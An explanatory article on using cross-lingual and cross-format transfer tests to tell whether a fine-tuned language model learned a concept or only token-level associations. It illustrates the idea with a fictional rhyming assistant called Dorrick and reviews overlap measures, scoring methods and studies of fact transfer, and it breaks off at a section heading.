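# Cross-lingual and cross-format transfer as a control for token overlap

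## What is the test, and what is it meant to rule out?

Cross-lingual and cross-format transfer tests examine what a language model has learned from its training text. In a cross-lingual test, researchers teach a model something in one language and question it in another. In a cross-format test, they keep the language the same but change the form of the text, for example from encyclopedia articles to a conversation. Either change removes many of the words that the training text and the test would otherwise share. If the model still responds correctly, a learned link between particular words is a poor explanation of its success.

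Suppose a developer writes several hundred English documents about a fictional assistant called Dorrick. The documents say in many wordings that Dorrick always answers in rhyme, but none contains a rhyme. The developer trains a model on them, then tells the model that it is Dorrick and asks how long to boil an egg. The model replies with a couplet. It has clearly learned something from the documents, but the couplet alone does not show whether it learned a fact about Dorrick or a habit triggered by the name.

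### Tokens, scripts and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). A separate program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (one byte holds a plain English letter), finds the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare ones stay in pieces, so "Dorrick" might become "D", "orr" and "ick".

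Each token has an index number, and the model receives only these numbers. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) represents a text as a sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, where each tᵢ is between 0 and V − 1 and V is the size of the vocabulary (65,536 in the paper's models). "Rhyme" and its Spanish equivalent "rima" are different numbers that carry no information about their shared meaning, so the model has to learn any connection between them in training.

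Tokenizers also split words into more tokens in some languages than in others. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison across 100 natural languages, reports that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, averages 1.3 tokens per English word, 1.5 per French word and 1.7 per German word. The tokenizer of the much older GPT-2 uses 7.5 tokens per Hindi word.

A script is the set of characters used to write one or more languages. English, French and Vietnamese use the Latin script, while Arabic and Chinese each use a different one. Languages that share a script can also share whole words. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, give the example of "Paris", which same-script languages spell identically. A French translation of an English sentence about Paris keeps the word unchanged, while an Arabic translation writes it in entirely different letters.

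Training usually has at least two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of books, web pages and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. Most of what the model can do with Spanish, eggs or rhyme comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as the Dorrick documents. The collection can contain examples of a behavior, like a hundred rhymed replies, or statements about it, like "Dorrick always answers in rhyme." Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, call the examples demonstrations and the statements descriptions. Declarative training means training on descriptions.

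A model that acts on a description after training has to use information that is not in its prompt, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define it as recalling facts from training and using them at test time, even though the prompt does not directly concern those facts. They studied it with invented chatbots much like Dorrick, two of which reappear in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). Evans (2026), in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, adds that the reasoning must be non-trivial and that its steps must not appear in the model's context. Evans also concedes that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned or merely memorized, so they look for cases where memorizing seems very unlikely. Changing the language or the format is a systematic way to produce such cases.

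### Two ways to learn that Dorrick rhymes

The couplet about the egg could come from a chain of associations between words. During fine-tuning, the tokens of "Dorrick" come shortly before "rhyme", "verse" and "couplets" hundreds of times, so the model learns to treat those words as more likely after the name. It has already learned in pretraining that lines ending in "through" and "you" tend to follow English text about rhymes and couplets. When the prompt names Dorrick, the name makes words about verse more likely, which in turn makes rhyming lines more likely, and the model produces a couplet. Nothing in this chain represents an assistant that has a rule about its replies. If the documents had included a few sample rhymes, the name could have led directly to rhyming text. Berglund and colleagues guarded against that by checking manually that their reworded descriptions contained no examples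 of the task.

Alternatively, the documents may have taught the model the fact that an assistant named Dorrick replies in rhyme. In that case, when the prompt identifies the model as Dorrick, the model retrieves this fact, applies it to its own reply, and writes a rhyming answer about eggs. This process doesn't depend on the English word "rhyme", which was only one of the ways the documents conveyed the fact.

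These are the two hypotheses that a transfer test sets against each other, and two definitions make the difference exact. The *surface form* of a word or statement is its exact spelling, and so, for a given tokenizer, one particular sequence of tokens. "Rhyme", "verse" and "rima" are three surface forms. A *language-independent concept* is an internal state of the model that meets two conditions:

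- Expressions with the same meaning lead the model to that state, or to one very near it, whatever their language. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes "language-agnostic" representations in these terms.
- The model's later computation draws on that state to produce the output.

The second condition matters because a model could represent "rhyme" and "rima" almost identically and still have learned to link Dorrick only to the English word. A *surface association* is a learned link between surface forms and an output. A *concept-mediated* reply passes through a language-independent concept.

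In one experiment, Meinke and Evans trained models on statements that the teachers in a certain country are mostly women, or mostly men, and then had the models write profiles of teachers from that country. A skeptic could say that the models learned only a surface association between the country's name and the word "female", which appeared together in training, so that the name now made "Female" more probable. Meinke and Evans call this explanation "associative learning based on matching keywords".

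An experimenter must first rule out two simpler reasons a model might answer with a couplet. The prompt may ask for rhyme, in which case the model only has to follow an instruction, or the fine-tuning data may contain the egg question with a rhymed reply, which the model only has to repeat. Berglund and colleagues distinguish both from the case they are interested in, where the crucial training document shares no keywords with the prompt.

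### Why a paraphrase is a weak check

The easiest way to find out whether a model depends on wording is to change the wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies this reasoning to exam questions: if a model relies on familiar surface forms, its accuracy should fall when the phrasing changes and the knowledge needed stays the same. The logic is sound, but a faithful paraphrase leaves much of the original text in place. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used a Google model to reword mathematics problems, with instructions to keep every number, neither add nor remove entities or units, and stay in the original language. Such rules protect the meaning, but they also preserve the names and numbers that a memorized answer is most likely to depend on.

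Rewording "Dorrick always answers in rhyme" as "Dorrick always gives its answers in rhyme" keeps every token that could matter. "Whatever you ask, Dorrick will reply in verse" drops "rhyme" but keeps the name, and "verse" and "rhyme" often appear together in English text. For their training sets, Berglund and colleagues reworded each description in 300 ways, and Meinke and Evans had GPT-4 write 200 phrasings of theirs, because earlier work had found that varied wording helps a model use what it reads. After that many versions, hardly any English expression for answering in rhyme would be new to the model at test time.

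Experimenters can remove more of the shared words while staying in English. Meinke and Evans wrote statements that mentioned only a country's largest cities and then asked about the country. They also replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words such as "man" and "woman", so the words they later looked for in the output never appeared near the country's name. Berglund and colleagues identified a chatbot in the prompt only by the company that made it, and put the link between company and chatbot in a separate document. For Dorrick, that would mean asking for a reply from "the assistant that Halvern Labs makes".

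These are better checks than a plain paraphrase, but they have drawbacks. The Halvern version requires the model to combine two facts, which it may fail to do. Rome and Italy often occur together in English text, so the model could still connect them through word association. Each manipulation also removes only the words that the experimenters thought to remove, whereas a translation replaces nearly all the words.

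### What the two hypotheses predict

Suppose the developer now tells the model in Spanish that it is Dorrick and asks, in Spanish, how long to boil an egg. This changes the tokens in both the question and the behavior. To rhyme in Spanish, the model can't use "through" and "you" and needs Spanish endings, such as "hervor" and "sabor". The name may still trigger the English words for verse, but those words lead to English verse. The surface hypothesis therefore predicts ordinary Spanish prose, or possibly an English couplet, while the concept hypothesis predicts Spanish rhyme. A fair test has to allow for the name, which usually stays the same in translation.

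Changing the format from documents to conversation removes the phrasing around the name, though it removes fewer tokens than translation does because the language stays the same. The documents describe Dorrick in the third person, in sentences like "Dorrick answers in rhyme", and a model could learn to finish such sentences perfectly without learning anything more. In a conversation, somebody addresses the model as Dorrick and asks about eggs, and the model has to answer in rhyme rather than produce the word "rhyme". Berglund and colleagues draw the same distinction between recalling a description and acting on it.

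| Test after training on English documents | Tokens in common with training | Prediction if the model learned a surface association | Prediction if the reply is concept-mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question: how does Dorrick answer? | Nearly all | "In rhyme" | "In rhyme" |
| The same question in other English words | The name and many others | "In rhyme", perhaps less reliably | "In rhyme" |
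| English conversation with Dorrick | The name and common English words | Few rhymes, or a remark that Dorrick rhymes | Rhymes in English |
| Spanish conversation, name unchanged | The name and little else | Spanish prose, or a stray English couplet | Rhymes in Spanish |
| Arabic conversation, name in Arabic letters | Almost none | No more rhyme than before training | Rhymes in Arabic |

The top two rows barely separate the hypotheses, which is why success in the training language settles so little. The bottom row separates them best, but its last cell takes two things for granted. The model must be able to rhyme in Arabic at all, and it must recognize the Arabic spelling as the same name. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, make that second step explicit by treating translation as a fact in its own right. Their scheme,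 with birth years as the thing learned, is:

(x in English, birth year, 1998) and (x in English, translation, x in Arabic) → (x in Arabic, birth year, 1998)

The model needs both facts on the left to infer the one on the right. Hu and colleagues gave their characters made-up names such as "ReverentDawn" so that the model could not have learned their birth years in pretraining. Dorrick is fictional for the same reason.

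Success on this test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If a model rhymes in Arabic when given an Arabic spelling of the name, a surface association can hardly explain the result. If it does not rhyme, it may have learned only associations between English words, or it may have learned the fact but not connected the two names. Gaber and colleagues note that natural languages differ in script, grammar, segmentation, token vocabulary and data distribution all at once, so a failure to transfer between two of them does not by itself show which difference caused it. High scores can also mislead. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, urge researchers to distinguish cross-lingual transfer, a method of evaluation, from the ability to form abstractions across languages, because overlapping words or the position of the right answer in a list can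 raise a transfer score without that ability.

### Between the two hypotheses

A model need not fit either description neatly. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that fine-tuning often works by adding a fixed push to the model's internal activity, toward a general concept the model already has. In their codename experiments, they can apply this push at the codename's tokens alone. If Dorrick worked like this, the familiar spelling of the name would trigger the general concept of rhyming. The model would rhyme in Spanish if the prompt used that spelling, but would probably stop rhyming if the name were written in Arabic letters.

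A model can link concepts without understanding them. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models associate concepts whether or not they are related. The mechanism that lets a model infer "speaks French" from "lives in Paris" can also lead it to infer a programming language from a place of residence, if the training data happen to pair the two. A transfer test can therefore show that what the model learned is independent of one language's words, but not that the model has a good reason for the connection.

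Languages also differ in how far they share concepts inside a model. Riemenschneider and Frank describe a range from separate encodings for "house", "casa" and "Haus" to a single concept of a dwelling shared by all three words. In the multilingual models they examined, the overlap between languages partly followed script and language family. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes multilingual representations as "neither fully independent nor fully entangled", with more overlap between more similar languages. Gaber and colleagues call the failure of knowledge to pass from one language to another compartmentalization, and measure its degree.

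A model might hold one concept for Spanish and Italian and another for Arabic. Spanish documents about Dorrick could then lead it to rhyme in Italian but not in Arabic, and the Arabic failure would not show that the model had stored only Spanish spellings. The Italian success could also be due to token overlap, because the word for "rhyme" is "rima" in both Spanish and Italian.

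## How is a fair test built and scored?

Shared words such as "rima" are only one kind of token overlap that survives translation. A fair transfer test has to remove such overlap, or at least measure it, and guard against right answers that don't come from transfer, such as lucky guesses. Researchers have developed most of these safeguards for tests of factual knowledge, because checking where somebody was born is simpler than judging whether a reply rhymes.

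### Overlap that survives translation

Names cause the most trouble because, as *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) points out, facts typically concern named things such as people, institutions and series. An English document and a Catalan question about the same person will usually share the tokens most closely tied to the fact. Gaber and colleagues avoided this by inventing names and transliterating them (spelling out their sound in the other script), so the English and Arabic versions had no tokens in common. In one experiment, *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) instead used facts whose names and answers had the same tokens in all five languages tested. Because the overlap was equal across languages, it couldn't explain why one language did better than another.

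The answer may look the same in both languages. *LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about recent films, music and sports, including one about the final score of a baseball game, with options such as "5-1" and "3-2". A model trained on an English report of the game could choose the right digits in a French question just by matching the team names and the date. An experimenter can avoid this by asking for something each language has its own word for, such as the weather at the game.

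A common alphabet also lets related words and loanwords share tokens. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (Zhang, Jencks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "university" and "universidad", which both contain the token "universi". Using languages with different scripts removes nearly all of this overlap. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap at or near zero for three closely related pairs: Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. The remaining overlap often comes from code-switching, the mixing of two languages in one text. According to *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), the tokens that have similar meanings in English and in Chinese or Arabic are often English words that entered the other language's text in this way. Experimenters can filter out lines that mix languages before training.

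Experimenters can also remove overlap without changing the script. *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages* (2022) describes an experiment with Hindi and Marathi, which use the same script. The experimenters shifted the character codes of the Hindi text so that the only tokens it shared with the Marathi text were those they chose to keep. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) does much the same with token numbers and compares full overlap, 1,000 shared tokens and no overlap. Renumbering is the cleanest method because it leaves grammar and meaning unchanged. But the experimenters have to train a model on the renumbered text, since an existing model has not learned what the new numbers stand for.

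### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of vocabulary overlap is the Jaccard index. It is the number of different tokens that two languages share, divided by the number of different tokens found in either of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of tokens in the two languages' texts. The index is 0 if the sets share no tokens and 1 if they are identical.

Zhang and colleagues give the sentence pair "The university is very big." and "La universidad es muy grande." Their tokenizer splits the nouns into "universi" + "ty" and "universi" + "dad". If each of the other words and the period counts as one token, both sentences have seven tokens. They share two, "universi" and the period, which leaves 7 + 7 − 2 = 12 different tokens, so J = 2/12, or about 0.17. Removing the period lowers J to 1/11, or about 0.09, so punctuation accounted for nearly half of the measured overlap.

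For this reason, Zhang and colleagues exclude punctuation when they compare whole collections of text. They also draw equal amounts of text from each language and weight tokens by how often they occur. With this weighting, a token that appears 100 times in the English sample and twice in the Spanish one adds 2 to the top of the fraction and 100 to the bottom, so an occasional borrowing counts for very little.

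The overlap between two languages can differ greatly from the overlap between two versions of a particular question. Qi and colleagues found an overlap index of 0.76 for Russian and Ukrainian with the tokenizer of BLOOM-3b, an older multilingual model. But when they asked the model where David Cameron worked, it answered "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two versions of that question had an overlap of only 0.17. They attribute the error to the low overlap, though one example isn't enough to establish the cause. The example does show that experimenters should compute overlap for their own training documents and test questions rather than rely on a figure for the two languages as a whole.

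### Other ways to a right answer

Even with no token overlap, a model may answer a Persian question correctly because it read the fact in Persian. Pretraining text is usually too large for experimenters to check. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, assuming that training text in the other languages rarely mentions them. Gaber and colleagues made up their facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles.

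Guo and colleagues object to invented facts because such facts may fail to transfer simply because they fit poorly with what a model already knows. They instead used real events from at least six months after the end of the model's training data. They also asked the model to summarize each event briefly, and discarded the event if the summary contained correct details. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used the most laborious method, deleting real facts from the training data.

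A model can also infer the answer from a cue, such as a name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have recalled where Lindgren was born, or it may only have associated a Swedish-sounding name with Sweden. A Persian name can suggest an Iranian city in the same way. These associations work in any language the model can process, so changing the language does not remove them.

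In a multiple-choice test, the remedy is to choose better distractors, which are the wrong options. Suppose the question is where an Iranian poet was born. If the distractors are Paris, Lima and Oslo, the model can guess the answer from the poet's name. If they are other large Iranian cities, the model needs to know where the poet was born. Oji and colleagues call these distractors "hard". Their "random" distractors are answers drawn from other questions about the same kind of fact.

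Even with good distractors, a test has a floor, which is the score a model reaches without having been taught the facts. The floor is often higher than chance, which is 25% with four options. Gaber and colleagues found that models with no training on their invented facts scored about 34%. On a second set of questions, about fictional people with common first and last names, the untrained score was about 60%. They suspect that some of these names belonged to real people in the training data, or that the questions were flawed. A model that scored 60% on that set after training in another language would have shown no transfer. Researchers therefore have to measure the floor by giving the same questions to a model that could not have learned the answers.

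### Scoring what crosses

A low score in the second language may simply mean that the model never learned the facts in the first. Researchers therefore often count only the questions that the model answers correctly in the source language, the one in which it met the fact. The transfer score, which Goldman and colleagues defined for this purpose, is:

transfer score = questions right in both languages / questions right in the source language

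If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly in English, and 20 of those 50 also in Persian, its transfer score is 40%. Dividing the 20 by all 100 questions gives an overall score of 20%, which also depends on how much the model learned in English.

The transfer score also has weaknesses. A model that has learned very few facts can score well by carrying those few over to another language. Some of its correct answers in English will be guesses, which leave nothing to carry over. The facts it has learned in English are often about famous people and places, which may be easier to guess in any language. Persian accuracy on the questions the model got wrong in English is a useful check. If it is as high as on the questions the model got right, the facts it learned in English did not help it in Persian.

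Accuracy considers only the model's top choice, while RankC, short for ranking-based consistency, compares the order in which the model ranks all the options in two languages. Qi and colleagues devised it to measure agreement separately from correctness. For a question with M options, the score is:

RankC = Σⱼ wⱼ × P@j, with wⱼ = e^(M−j) / Σₖ e^(M−k)

P@j is the share of the top j options in one language that are also among the top j in the other. Both sums run from 1 to M, and the weights wⱼ make agreement near the top of the list count most. Qi and colleagues give the example of a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. In English, the model ranks the options Italian, English, Russian. In Spanish, it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The top choices agree, so P@1 = 1. The top two have only one option in common, so P@2 = 1/2, and P@3 has to be 1 because all three options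 are on both lists. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, RankC is 0.88, even though the model's top choice is wrong in both languages.

Qi and colleagues found that, across 53 languages, RankC correlated strongly with vocabulary overlap in their test questions (0.69 to 0.74, depending on the model) and more weakly with how closely two languages are related (0.28 to 0.40). They suggest that facts may transfer between languages mainly through shared tokens. This is plausible, but languages that share many tokens often share topics and sources too, and a correlation can't separate the effects of each.

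RankC scores need a baseline too, because two unrelated rankings of ten options would score about 16% on average, as some options land near the top of both lists by chance. Papers also use the name for two different measures. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the formula above, but Oji and colleagues use "RankC" for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The *Godfather* rankings score 0.88 with the formula above but 0.5 with Spearman's correlation, so scores from the two measures aren't comparable.

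### Deleting facts from Persian

Oji and colleagues combined most of these safeguards in one experiment. Their test set, SIFT, has 500 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals, occupations and places of death. Of these, 386 concern globally known subjects and 114 concern subjects from the Persian-speaking world. Each fact links a subject to an object, for example Albert Einstein to Princeton, where he died. A native speaker wrote five Persian sentence patterns for each kind of fact. To test a model, the researchers put the right answer and four wrong ones into each pattern. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, on average, as its answer.

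They started from a small model with 572 million parameters (the adjustable weights) that had learned from English text and some code. They then continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some of the earlier data so that it wouldn't forget its English facts. English and Persian use different scripts and have almost no vocabulary in common. The researchers trained one model on the full Persian text and three on versions from which they had removed the 500 facts more or less thoroughly:

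- *Pair removal* deleted every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object, about 0.6% of the Persian tokens.
- *Subject removal* deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject at all, 8.5% of the tokens.
- *Replacement* also took out every sentence about the subject, but put a neutral sentence containing the name in its place.

For a further model, which served as a control, 7.8% of the Persian text was deleted at random, but every sentence that mentioned a subject or an object from the test was kept. The table shows accuracy in Persian with hard distractors.

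| Persian training text | All 500 facts | Facts right in English | Facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random removal | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Pair removal | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Subject removal | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Replacement | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

The English-only model scored 26.0%, which serves as the floor; pure chance would give 20%. Random removal made almost no difference, so the lower scores after subject removal aren't due to the smaller amount of text. Pair removal was too weak. The model still correctly answered 30.1% of the facts it had missed in English, which suggests it was learning them from Persian. Oji and colleagues think it pieced facts together across sentences. It could do this if one sentence named Einstein and the next mentioned Princeton.

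Subject removal is the main test. The model got 258 facts right in English, and it also got 103 of those (39.9%) right in Persian. Of the 242 facts it missed in English, it got 59 (24.4%) right in Persian. The gap is 15.5 points. If it existed only because some facts are easier to guess, the English-only model should have a gap of similar size, but its gap is only 3.4 points. So some knowledge crossed from English to Persian without a shared script or any Persian sentences about the subjects.

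Oji and colleagues describe this transfer as very limited, which is true when the score is measured against 100%. But even the model trained on the full Persian text, which could learn the facts directly, reached only 59.7% on the facts it knew in English. The score after subject removal lies a little under two fifths of the way from the English-only model's 27.5% to that figure. Some kinds of fact couldn't have shown transfer at all. For example, every model's accuracy on places of death stayed near or below the floor in both languages. Guessing lowers the score further. If the model guessed evenly among the five options whenever it didn't know an answer, about 60 of its 258 right answers in English were lucky guesses.

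Subject removal is also a harsh test because it deletes the Persian spelling of the name along with the facts. The model must connect a spelling it has never seen in Persian text with a person it knows from English, much as Dorrick's model would have to recognize its name in Arabic letters.

### Frequency and distractors

Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English training data. After subject removal, facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions scored near the floor. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, scores were 46% to 51%. Even for subjects with more than a million mentions, scores were well below the 82% achieved by the model trained on the full Persian text.

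The two groups of subjects scored differently mostly because the model knew much less about the Persian ones in English. The typical internationally known subject appeared about 196,000 times in the English data, and the typical Persian one only 284 times. With hard distractors, the transfer scores were 41.5% for the internationally known subjects and 25.0% for the Persian ones. The model answered only about 24 of the 114 Persian-related questions correctly in English, roughly what blind guessing would produce, so it had hardly any English knowledge of these subjects to transfer. The 25.0% score therefore doesn't show that Persian facts transfer poorly.

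The order reversed with random distractors. The transfer score was 55.2% for Persian-related facts and 48.7% for the others. The English-only model showed the same reversal, so Persian training can't be the cause. A Persian name suggests an Iranian answer, and random distractors are rarely Iranian, so a model can guess the answer from the name. Anyone using only random distractors would have concluded that the most obscure facts transferred best.

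Accuracy over all 500 facts was lower in the replacement condition (28.0%) than with subject removal (32.4%). This was the most surprising result, because seeing a name in neutral Persian sentences should make it easier to recognize. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model may have formed a shallow, purely Persian representation of each subject, which weakened its link to the English facts. They also consider repetition a possible cause, since all the neutral sentences came from only 100 patterns for each type of subject, and duplicated text is known to harm training.

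Both explanations may be unnecessary. When the researchers presented the same facts as questions and answers instead of statements, the order reversed, and replacement beat subject removal by 2.9 points with hard distractors and 5.7 with random ones. The other main results held in both formats. The harm from neutral sentences therefore seems to depend on the statement format, and it does not show that familiar names hinder transfer.

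### How much should a result change your mind?

An invented numerical example shows why success is stronger evidence than failure. Suppose that, before testing Dorrick's model in Arabic, the developer thinks it equally likely that the model learned a surface association or a concept. Suppose also that a model that learned the surface association would fail the Arabic test 90% of the time, while one that learned the concept would fail 60% of the time, since knowing the fact doesn't guarantee an Arabic rhyme.

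With 100 models of each kind, 90 surface learners and 60 concept learners would fail, so a model that fails has a 90/150 = 60% chance of being a surface learner, barely more than the 50% the developer started with. Ten surface learners and 40 concept learners would succeed, so a model that succeeds has a 40/50 = 80% chance of being a concept learner.

Better test design changes these numbers. If the developer first confirms that the model recognizes the Arabic name and can rhyme in Arabic, a concept learner might fail only 20% of the time. A failure would then raise the probability of a surface association to 90/110, or about 82%. A high floor makes a success less informative. If the test were so easy to guess that 30 of the surface learners and 50 of the concept learners passed, a success would raise the probability of a concept only to 50/80, or about 63%.

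## How far do facts fine-tuned in one language reach another?

The most direct test is to fine-tune a model on invented facts in English and then ask about them in another language. Researchers have done this several times since 2024, and the model usually answers correctly for some of the facts. How many depends heavily on the model, the language and, it seems, whether the names in the facts change in translation.

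### Birth years in nine languages

Hu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA2-13B-Chat, a model from 2023. They gave fictional characters random birth years from 1991 to 2010, so a blind guess is right 5% of the time. To answer in another language, the model had to know both the birth year and the foreign name. Hu and colleagues taught it these in two ways:

- In the *separate* condition, the two facts came in different training examples. One gave XenoGlimmer's birth year in English, and another asked for the German version of the name, "XenoSchimmer".
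- In the *adjacent* condition, a single example contained both facts, with the translation in parentheses after the English name, as in "MysticDawn (German: MystischerMorgen)".

They then asked, in German, when XenoSchimmer was born. Across nine languages, the model averaged 9.6% correct in the separate condition and 11.4% in the adjacent one. German did best, with 18% in both, followed by Polish with 16.5% and 18%. French and Italian scored between 8.5% and 10%. Arabic, with 4% and 6%, was no better than guessing.

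The model did even worse on the same kind of task in English, so its low cross-lingual scores need not reflect a language barrier. Hu and colleagues trained it on one character's birth year and, separately, on the statement that a second character was born in the same year. When asked for the second character's birth year, it scored 5% in the separate condition and 6% in the adjacent one. With both statements in the prompt, it scored 100%. The model could rarely combine two facts from its training, so its cross-lingual scores are weak evidence of whether it had stored the birth years as English word patterns.

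### A hundred facts about the future

In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions and answers about an imagined future without using invented names. One example was that people in 2048 track their health with "genetic analytics". They translated the questions and answers into 16 other languages and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, on one language at a time. Then they asked reworded questions in all 17 languages.

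Ten of the languages are high-resource, meaning the web contains a lot of text in them: English, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Korean, Swedish and Danish. The other seven are low-resource: Tamil, Mongolian, Welsh, Swahili, Zulu, Turkmen and Scottish Gaelic. After training on the English facts, the model answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. Facts generally transferred more easily to high-resource languages than to low-resource ones, and most easily among related languages such as Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

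GPT-4o-mini's limited knowledge of Zulu may explain part of the loss, but three other results indicate that it doesn't explain all of it. The model answered 84% of simple common-sense questions correctly in Zulu. When the researchers fine-tuned it directly on low-resource languages, it reached about 80% in them. It also transferred facts better when the researchers put them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. With the English fact in its prompt, the model still has to understand a Zulu question and write a Zulu answer, but it no longer has to recall the fact, so some of the loss comes from recall.

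The 19% may even overstate the transfer. Of the 100 answers, 24 are years, and nine of those are 2040, so a model that had learned only to answer "2040" whenever a question asks for a year would score 9% in any language. The model's 0% score in Zulu before fine-tuning doesn't account for guesses learned this way. The right baseline would be the score of a model fine-tuned on similar questions with different answers.

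In another experiment, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained the model on conflicting answers to the same questions, one in English and one in Turkmen, and then asked the questions in other languages. The model's replies agreed with the English answer 90% of the time in Danish and 70% of the time on average across all the languages they asked in. How well a fact transfers therefore depends on the language it was trained in as well as the language of the question.

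### Names that stay the same

Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, returned to invented people but made the names easier to translate. They created 400 people with Polish names, which other languages often leave unchanged, and gave each a birth date, a death date and a home in one of Poland's 20 largest cities. They fine-tuned models on all 400 people in English and on half of them in a second language, to show the models what such questions look like in that language. They then tested the models in that language on the other half. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time for cities and almost never for dates.

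| Model | French | Italian | Polish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 46.8% | 46.1% | 27.9% | 26.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 1B | 36.1% | 34.1% | 37.1% | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 26.6% | 27.9% | 22.9% | 16.2% | 7.8% |

These scores are far above chance, though the best is below half. Model size doesn't explain them well, since the Llama model with 1 billion parameters beat the one with 8 billion in Polish and Japanese.

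Lasik and colleagues also tried CLiKA, an older benchmark in which the names do change between languages. Llama 8B scored only 7% on it in French and 11% in Italian. They attribute CLiKA's low scores to mistakes in translating names. This is plausible for Chinese, where the model translated none of the names correctly, but it can't be the whole explanation for French, where it translated 89% correctly. The model seems to have known most of the French names but been unable to use them to recall the facts. Hu and colleagues found the same two-step problem, and keeping names unchanged removes the extra step. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

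More pretraining on text in the second language can also help. Additional Polish text raised Llama 8B's score in Polish from 27.9% to 42.4%. Additional Japanese text raised the Japanese score from 14.9% to 18.8%, while additional Chinese text made almost no difference.

### Reasoning crosses better than recall

Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as a fact, and skills appear to cross languages much more easily. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, fine-tuned four models with about 7 billion parameters each, mostly in English, and tested them in nine other languages. Their measure is the cross-lingual transfer ratio, which corrects the transfer score for guessing:

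transfer ratio = (transfer score − A) / (1 − A)

A is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 for four-option questions. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions correctly in English and 70 of the same questions correctly in Chinese. Its transfer score is 70%, and its transfer ratio is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%. If it got only 25 right in Chinese, as expected from guessing, the ratio would be zero.

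One experiment used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background facts. The researchers included all of the relevant facts in the prompt, or only two, one or none. The fewer facts they supplied, the more the model had to recall and the lower the transfer ratio was. The comparison is clean because the questions stayed the same throughout.

They also wrote tasks that need no stored facts: arithmetic, logical deductions about made-up things, and instructions such as swapping the second and fifth words in a list. In seven of the nine languages, the transfer ratio was often above 90%. The exceptions depended on the model. LLaMA-2 and Mistral, for instance, did badly in Arabic and Hebrew. Models made by training them further in Arabic or Hebrew did much better, with the ratio passing 95% in Hebrew, so weak command of the language does seem to have been the obstacle in these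 cases.

Token overlap may explain some of this success. An addition problem contains the same digits in English and French, and the model answered every task by choosing a letter from A to D. But the word-swapping task used words in the test language, so the model could not solve it by matching English words.

The scores for reasoning and facts are also less comparable than they appear. A fine-tuning set contains many examples of addition, and the model had probably been trained on addition in many languages during pretraining. An invented birth year is new, and the model can't infer it from anything else it has learned. High transfer for reasoning therefore shows that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior across languages, but not that a new fact should transfer equally well.

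### Facts from a single Wikipedia

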